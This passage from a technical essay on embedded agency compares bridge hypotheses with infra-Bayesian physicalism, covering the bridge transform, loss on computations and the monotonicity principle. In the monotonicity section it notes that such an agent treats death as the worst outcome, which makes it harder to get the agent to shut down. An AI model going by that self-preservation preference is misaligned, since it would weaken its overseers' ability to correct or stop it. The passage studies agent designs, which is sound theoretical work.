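Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network as policies. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, and adding layers raised it much more than widening them did. In networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, interactivity collapsed and the actions followed no predictable pattern. The paper plots the scores but doesn't give the numbers. No network had more than four layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues suspect that unstable training explains part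 of the difference.

The results concern methods for continual learning and provide no evidence about embedding, because no simulated world computes the agent or can damage it. The need to keep learning also follows from the score, which is zero if the predictor stops learning, because its two copies then make the same errors.

### Being embedded and knowing it

The agent in this experiment predicts its own behaviour but has no environment to be embedded in. Self-AIXI also has a self-model, but its computation runs outside the environment. An agent can also be embedded without a self-model. For example, a patch of cells that outputs 1 in every cycle predicts nothing, but the environment computes it and a glider can destroy it.

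Embedding and self-modelling are therefore logically independent. An agent is embedded if its environment computes it, whether or not the agent's own computation includes a self-model. Giving Self-AIXI a better self-model would not make the environment compute it, and a program on the tape would still be embedded if its self-model were deleted.

An agent can be embedded in its environment without believing that it is. Someone who says that self-prediction makes an agent embedded may mean only that the agent comes to believe this. Soares describes an inductor that lacks this belief. It considers only programs up to a certain length and runs each for at most a fixed number of steps per turn. Suppose it runs a million programs for 1,000 steps each. It then needs about a billion steps per turn, and so does any environment that computes it. Every environment it considers runs for at most 1,000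 steps per turn, which is too few to compute the inductor, so it gives zero probability to its own existence. Soares mentions AIXI*tl* as an agent limited in this way.

A self-model would not correct the mistake. The inductor could log its outputs and learn to predict the next one very well, while every one of its hypotheses about the world still leaves the inductor out.

An embedded Bayesian agent can also make the opposite mistake. Its hypotheses include universes that compute the agent along with everything else. Even if its planner runs on a separate machine, the agent may give most of its weight to one of these universes, because such a universe can produce exactly the same history as two machines exchanging signals.

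An agent can correctly believe that it is embedded in an environment without knowing where in that environment it is. *Embedded Agency* points out that an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which leaves the agent without well-defined input and output channels. Two identical patches on one grid that have received identical inputs so far have the same internal state and the same self-model, and both self-models may be perfectly accurate. If a glider is heading for one of the patches, neither can work out from its self-model whether it is the one in danger.

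## Locating the reasoner in a physical world

A self-model does not refer to any place in the world, so neither of the two identical patches could learn whether the glider is heading for it by collecting more data about its own behaviour. People can also be ignorant of where in the world their reasoning happens. Aristotle thought the brain was an organ for cooling the blood, though he could presumably predict his own actions as well as anyone.

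Two proposals try to connect a reasoner to the physical system it runs on. One gives each hypothesis a rule that links physical states to the reasoner's data. The other gives the reasoner its own source code and a way to work out which physical worlds run that code.

### A world and a bridge

Bensinger proposed bridge hypotheses because AIXI cannot reason properly about its own hardware. Each hypothesis has two parts. The physical description $W$ covers the whole world, including the machine that does the reasoning, which gets no special status. The bridge rule $B$ specifies which physical states correspond to the reasoner's data. To make a prediction, the reasoner works out what happens in $W$ and uses $B$ to translate the result into data.

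Simplicity has to count over both parts. With a prior like AIXI's, the weight would be

$$w(W,B)\;\propto\;2^{-(\ell(W)+\ell(B))}$$

where $\ell$ is length in bits. For example, suppose a robot's camera has a single light-sensitive cell and produces one datum per second, 1 for light and 0 for dark. The only light in the workshop is a lamp on a timer, on for two seconds and off for one. After 1,000 seconds, all of these hypotheses fit the data:

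| Physical description | Bridge rule | Bits for the world | Bits for the bridge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop with a lamp on a timer | Lamp rule: the datum is 1 when the lamp is on | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| Workshop with a lamp on a timer | Cell rule: the datum is 1 when the camera's cell holds a charge | 200 | 26 | 226 |
| A stone that never changes | A list of the datum for every second | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

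If only the physical description counted, the stone would rank first. Bensinger warns that favouring simple bridges too strongly is also a mistake, because the reasoner will then conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own data. Such a world can rank first even when the description and the bridge are counted together. The bare pattern "1, 1, 0, repeat", with a bridge that copies it, needs perhaps 20 bits, fewer than any row of the table. The workshop's longer description is justified only if the robot has more varied data, such as images and sounds, that the same description can explain.

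The lamp rule starts with 64 times the weight of the cell rule, but a harmless test can distinguish them. Suppose engineers warm the camera so that its cell charges in the dark, and the datum is 1. If the lamp rule gives this a probability of 1% and the cell rule gives it 99%, the odds become about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the cell rule. After a second test with the same result, they are about 153 to 1.

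The robot has now learned something about anvils, because under the cell rule its data depend on a part that an anvil can crush, whereas under the lamp rule they continue for as long as the lamp works. But the cell rule must also specify what follows when there is no cell, which might be an endless run of zeros or no data at all. The robot can't survive any test that would distinguish these, so which one it expects depends on its prior, as it did for AIXI.

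Bensinger wants bridges for more than the senses. They could link a decision to a motor, or a reading of memory use to a memory chip. A robot might then believe that its choices come from its comparison chip. It could predict what a magnet will do to that chip from what magnets do to other chips, without ever having recorded a wrong pull. People learned about their own brains in much this way, by studying other people's and concluding that they had the same organ.

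### Whether a bridge only moves the boundary

One commenter on Bensinger's proposal worried about any view that sharply separates an agent's own information processing from everything outside it. If a reasoner needs bridge rules, its designers must decide exactly which of its internal processes count as data. The boundary between agent and environment would then remain as a boundary between data and world.

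Bensinger answers that a reasoner must distinguish its data from its hypotheses in some way, but does not have to treat them as separate things. A bridge hypothesis can identify a datum with a charge in a cell, which heat, magnets and anvils can all affect. In a follow-up, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses*, he nevertheless calls bridge hypotheses extremely awkward and warns against drawing a permanent line between them and physical hypotheses. A commenter there saw no reason to try to remove them, since anyone who believes in a physical layer of reality needs some way to get from that layer to their perceptions.

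The objection is right that the designers still choose what counts as data. But a bridge connects two descriptions of one machine, whereas AIXI's boundary separates two machines that can only exchange signals. A more serious weakness is that the proposal is unfinished. Bensinger presents it as an open problem and doesn't formally define a physical world, specify a prior over bridges or give a rule for choosing actions.

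Another commenter suggested an agent that starts with a description of its own program, which it can obtain by a standard trick called quining. The agent tries to prove statements of the form "if this program responds to inputs in this way, then the world will behave in that way". In doing so, it would discover which events in the world act as its inputs and outputs. Someone replied that source code leaves out the contents of the registers and the voltages in the circuits. That is true, but the agent would look for those in the world.

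### The cost of a bridge

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, the Diffractor who devised the reluctant swimmer example, develop a theory that also starts from the agent's source code. They want to eliminate bridge rules, partly because they think a rule that picks out one computer in the universe and translates its states into data is probably longer than the laws of physics. A rule that picks out a cloud of dust is about as long, so an agent that relies on bridge rules starts out thinking it is as likely to be a dust cloud as a robot.

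Bridges also make some strange hypotheses too easy to describe. Suppose a robot considers the hypothesis that physics works normally until its camera shows black for ten seconds, after which anything may happen. This exception might take 15 bits to write in terms of the robot's data, but it would take far more in terms of physics, because the hypothesis would have to describe the camera as an arrangement of atoms. A robot that reasons from its data therefore takes seriously the possibility that covering its camera could change the laws of physics.

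They consider the reply that a long bridge adds to a universal predictor's error only once. A bridge of 1,000 bits adds at most about 1,000 bits of error in total, however long the predictor runs. They answer that a long bridge may set practical learners back much more. An agent that has to guess a password, and learns only whether each guess was right, needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the password's length.

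### Beliefs about physics and about programs

The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Appel's earlier work. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a way to analyse learning when one can't assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. In the terms used for AIXI, it is meant for agents that lack a grain of truth.

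An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set and judges each policy by the worst of them. For example, a hypothesis might include every distribution in which a lever pays out between 30% and 70% of the time, and the agent would plan for 30%. The set can leave unspecified whatever the agent is too small to model, so a hypothesis can be correct without describing the world completely.

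A physicalist hypothesis $\Theta$ covers both the physical state of the world, $\phi$, and a list $y$ of the outputs of every program in some finite collection. These outputs are mathematical facts, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know them all, and they may be connected to physical facts. For example, if a chip runs a chess program, the position of the pieces depends on the program's output.

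A simple case has one lamp and one program that returns 0 or 1. In a wired world, the lamp is on exactly when the program returns 1, while in an unwired world it is on regardless of what the program returns. In both worlds, the agent makes no assumption about the program's output.

### Which programs a world is running

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis of this kind and works out which programs the world is running. It adds a third item, the set $\alpha$ of outputs that the physical facts leave open. In the wired world, anyone who knew the wiring could read the program's answer from the lamp, so the lit lamp leaves only {1} open and the world must be running the program. In the unwired world, the lit lamp is compatible with {0, 1}, so the world need not be running it.

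In the general definition, $\theta$ is a distribution over triples $(y,\alpha,\phi)$, whose probabilities may sum to less than one. It belongs to the bridge transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{(i) } y\in\alpha \text{ wherever } \theta>0;\qquad \text{(ii) } \theta^{s}\in\Theta \text{ for every function } s \text{ from outputs to outputs}$$

We get $\theta^{s}$ by replacing each $y$ with $s(y)$, deleting the cases where $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$, and then dropping $\alpha$. The second condition means that changing the outputs in any way consistent with the physical facts still gives a distribution that $\Theta$ allows.

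The connection between a program's output and the world can also be probabilistic. Suppose the lamp is on 90% of the time if the program returns 1 and 20% of the time if it returns 0. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0.2 for a lit lamp and 0.1 for a dark one, so the two distributions overlap by 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the world is not running the program is at most this overlap.

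#### Finding one's own program

The agent's source code $G$ is among the programs. For each history $h$, a computation determines which action $G$ returns on $h$, and the bridge transform determines which of these computations a world must run. If a warehouse contains a wheel that turns left or right according to what $G$ returns after a red light, that world runs $G$ on the history "red light". The hypothesis can describe the warehouse only in terms of atoms, without specifying where the agent's camera is.

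A world may contain no copies of the agent, one copy or many. AIXI assumes it exists, but a physicalist agent can treat its own existence as evidence about the world. The physicalist agent's choices make no difference in worlds that never run its program, so those worlds don't affect what it chooses.

#### A loss defined on computations

The agent's goal is a loss function $L(y,\alpha)$, which depends on what programs return and which of them the world runs. A selfish agent attaches losses to the histories on which the world runs its own program. An agent that wants as many gliders as possible attaches them to computations of the Game of Life. The loss of a policy $\pi$ is

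$$L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\pi)\;=\;\max_{\theta}\;\sum_{y,\alpha,\phi}\theta(y,\alpha,\phi)\,L(y,\alpha)$$

where $\theta$ ranges over the members of $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ in which $G$ returns the actions that $\pi$ prescribes on every real history. A history is real if the world ran $G$ at each earlier stage and $G$ returned the recorded actions. With several hypotheses, the agent first combines their bridge transforms according to their prior weights. It then prefers the policy with the lowest loss.

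This can give the right answer for the magnet on the comparison chip. Suppose the robot has a correct hypothesis about its circuits, which predicts that the magnet will jam the chip and make the arm pull the wrong lever whatever $G$ returns. Once the magnet is in place, no physical event depends on $G$. A selfish agent treats this as the end of its history and assumes the worst possible reward, 0, for each remaining pull. The small payment for accepting the magnet can't make up for that, so the robot refuses. It can work this out from the circuits before the magnet has affected any of its actions.

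### The monotonicity problem

In the unwired world, the bridge transform allows the possibility that the program isn't running, but doesn't rule out that it is. In general, the transform never rules out that a program is running. Kosoy and Appel explain that a closer look at the world might always reveal small details that depend on further computations, and they want a more detailed description to only ever narrow the agent's uncertainty.

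Because of this, the worst-case rule restricts which goals the agent can have. Suppose a program simulates a person in pain, and the designers set the loss at 1 if the world runs it and 0 if it doesn't. In every world, the program might be running, so the worst-case loss is always 1. No action changes that loss, so the agent has no reason to prevent the simulation.

The framework in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* works as intended only if the agent's loss never increases when the world runs more computations, a restriction Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. In the comments on the paper, Kosoy gives the example of an agent that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. Its worst outcome must be experiencing neither, and its best must be experiencing both. For any agent that satisfies the principle, no world can be worse than nothing. If the agent is selfish,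 it must treat death as the worst outcome and can never be worse off for having more copies of itself, which Kosoy and Appel note makes it harder to get the agent to shut down.

People don't seem to have preferences like this, since they can imagine lives and worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel list four possible responses, roughly from most to least plausible:

- Humans are not perfect physicalists, so the principle need not apply to them.
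- Something is wrong with the formalism.
- An agent can never be certain that death is final, so what looks like a preference for death may be a belief about what follows it.
- The principle is correct, and people should accept its odd consequences.

They also argue that it might do little harm in practice. An AI that follows it would choose badly between the destruction of everything and something worse, but if those are the only options, something has probably already gone wrong. About a year later, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory.

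#### A version without the restriction

In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Ogren (2025) presents a revised transform, called the conservative bridge transform, and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. Roughly, the transform keeps only the possibilities in which the physical facts leave as many outputs open as they can. In the unwired world it keeps {0, 1} and drops {1}, so the agent concludes that the program isn't running. The loss from the simulated pain is then 0 in the unwired world and 1 in the wired world, which gives the agent a reason to cut the wire.

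Kosoy and Appel had mentioned a similar change in 2021 and rejected it because they expected it to interfere with learning. Ogren confirms that the revised transform loses one of the properties they wanted, which is that learning should only rule possibilities out. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a program's output or about its connection to physics. The conservative transform implies that the world doesn't run the program. If the agent then learns that the program returns 1, the transform implies that the world does run it, which it had previously ruled out.

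This may be less damaging than it looks. An agent inside the world can't learn that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the world computes it, so learning a program's output may be evidence that the program has run. But nobody has shown that agents can learn reliably under the new definition.

### What the theory assumes and what its authors have proved

Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform exists for every hypothesis on finite sets and has many desirable properties. For instance, applying it to its own output reveals nothing new. They also compare it with the ordinary model, in which an agent exchanges signals with a separate environment. A selfish physicalist agent assigns each policy the same loss as an ordinary agent would, as long as nothing simulates the agent on histories that don't occur. Ogren proves that the conservative transform always gives a consistent set of beliefs about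 which programs are running.

None of these results shows that a physicalist agent would learn to act well. Showing that would require a regret bound, a limit on how much worse the agent does than the best policy while it learns. Kosoy and Appel had none in 2021, and in 2025 Ogren called the missing learning theory the biggest hole in the framework. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

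There is also no obvious physicalist version of AIXI. Kosoy and Appel measure an agent's intelligence by how rarely a random policy does as well. If one in 1,024 random policies does, the agent scores 10 bits. The measure requires the agent to have source code, so it doesn't apply to an uncomputable agent such as AIXI. They expected computable agents to be able to reach any finite score, but had not proved it.

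They use the same point to answer a version of the training defence, according to which AIXI could learn physicalism as one more hypothesis. A selfish physicalist agent behaves like an ordinary agent with an unusual prior, but specifying that prior requires the agent's source code, which AIXI doesn't have. Even for an agent that has source code, if the code takes 10,000 bits, the prior starts with a weight of about $2^{-10{,}000}$.

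The two proposals affect the five assumptions in the Cartesian boundary differently:

| | Bridge hypotheses | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not predict its own behaviour | Drops this if a bridge covers the hardware that makes its choices | Keeps it, since the agent leaves its own program's outputs open |
| Its action is a free input | Has no rule for choosing actions | Makes the program's output the free input, wherever the program runs |
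| Its channels are fixed and reliable | Drops this for every sensor and motor that a bridge covers | Fixes the sets of actions and observations, but lets physical events interfere with them |
| Its computation runs outside the environment | Drops this | Drops this |
| It is stronger than anything in its hypotheses | Does not address this | Drops this, since a hypothesis can leave parts of the world open |
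| What the designers must supply | A list of what counts as data, and a prior over worlds and bridges | The agent's source code, a loss function, a prior over hypotheses and a trustworthy memory |

The change to the free input matters for the two warehouse robots with identical code. A physicalist agent evaluates what would happen if their shared program returned "left". Both robots would then go left, so the agent doesn't treat the other robot's swerve as fixed while varying its own.

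### Knowing which program one is

An agent can know which program it is without being able to predict what it will do. Suppose a robot's program tests whether a certain 300-digit number is prime, and the robot then presses a green button if it is and a red button if it isn't. A robot with access to its source code knows which program it is running, but it doesn't know which button it will press until the test finishes. Conversely, someone who has watched a ticket machine for a year may predict its every response without knowing anything about its program.

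Self-AIXI could not tell a sound circuit from a flawed one as long as both produced the same actions. An agent that can locate its program in a physical description can reason about which parts the program depends on and whether any of them is about to fail. But knowing its program doesn't tell the agent which copy of that program it is. If two identical robots have identical histories, a physicalist agent treats them as one computation happening in two places. In the 2021 version, a selfish agent's loss equals the loss of its best-off copy, so it might not mind an anvil falling on one robot if the other was safe.

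In infra-Bayesian physicalism, predicting its own output can even prevent an agent from locating itself. If the agent were certain that its program returns 1, then 1 would be the only possible output in both the wired and unwired worlds, so the bridge transform would count the program as running in both. Kosoy compares this to asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2, to which the answer is always yes.

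A confident self-model would also make the agent choose badly. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to pulling the left lever, which has a loss of 0.2, and 0.1 to pulling the right lever, which has a loss of 1. To evaluate a lever, the formula keeps only the cases in which the agent pulls it and doesn't rescale their probabilities. The left lever then scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the right lever 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the agent pulls the right lever, although its loss is five times larger. If the agent doesn't assign probabilities to its own choice, the scores are 0.2 and 1, and it pulls the left lever.

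The agent can still predict what its body will do. A physicalist hypothesis represents the program's output separately from the arm's movement, so the agent can leave the output open and assign ordinary probabilities to whether the arm carries it out. In the radioactive room, such a robot would account for accidental red presses when evaluating the output "green", so it would wait, whereas Self-AIXI and the embedded Bayesian agents would select green.

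The robot needs a correct hypothesis about the radiation to do this, and nobody has proved that it would learn one. If its log stores the button it pressed, a garbled press records an action that its program never returned. By Kosoy and Appel's definition, a history with such a record is not real, so the theory no longer specifies what the robot should do next.
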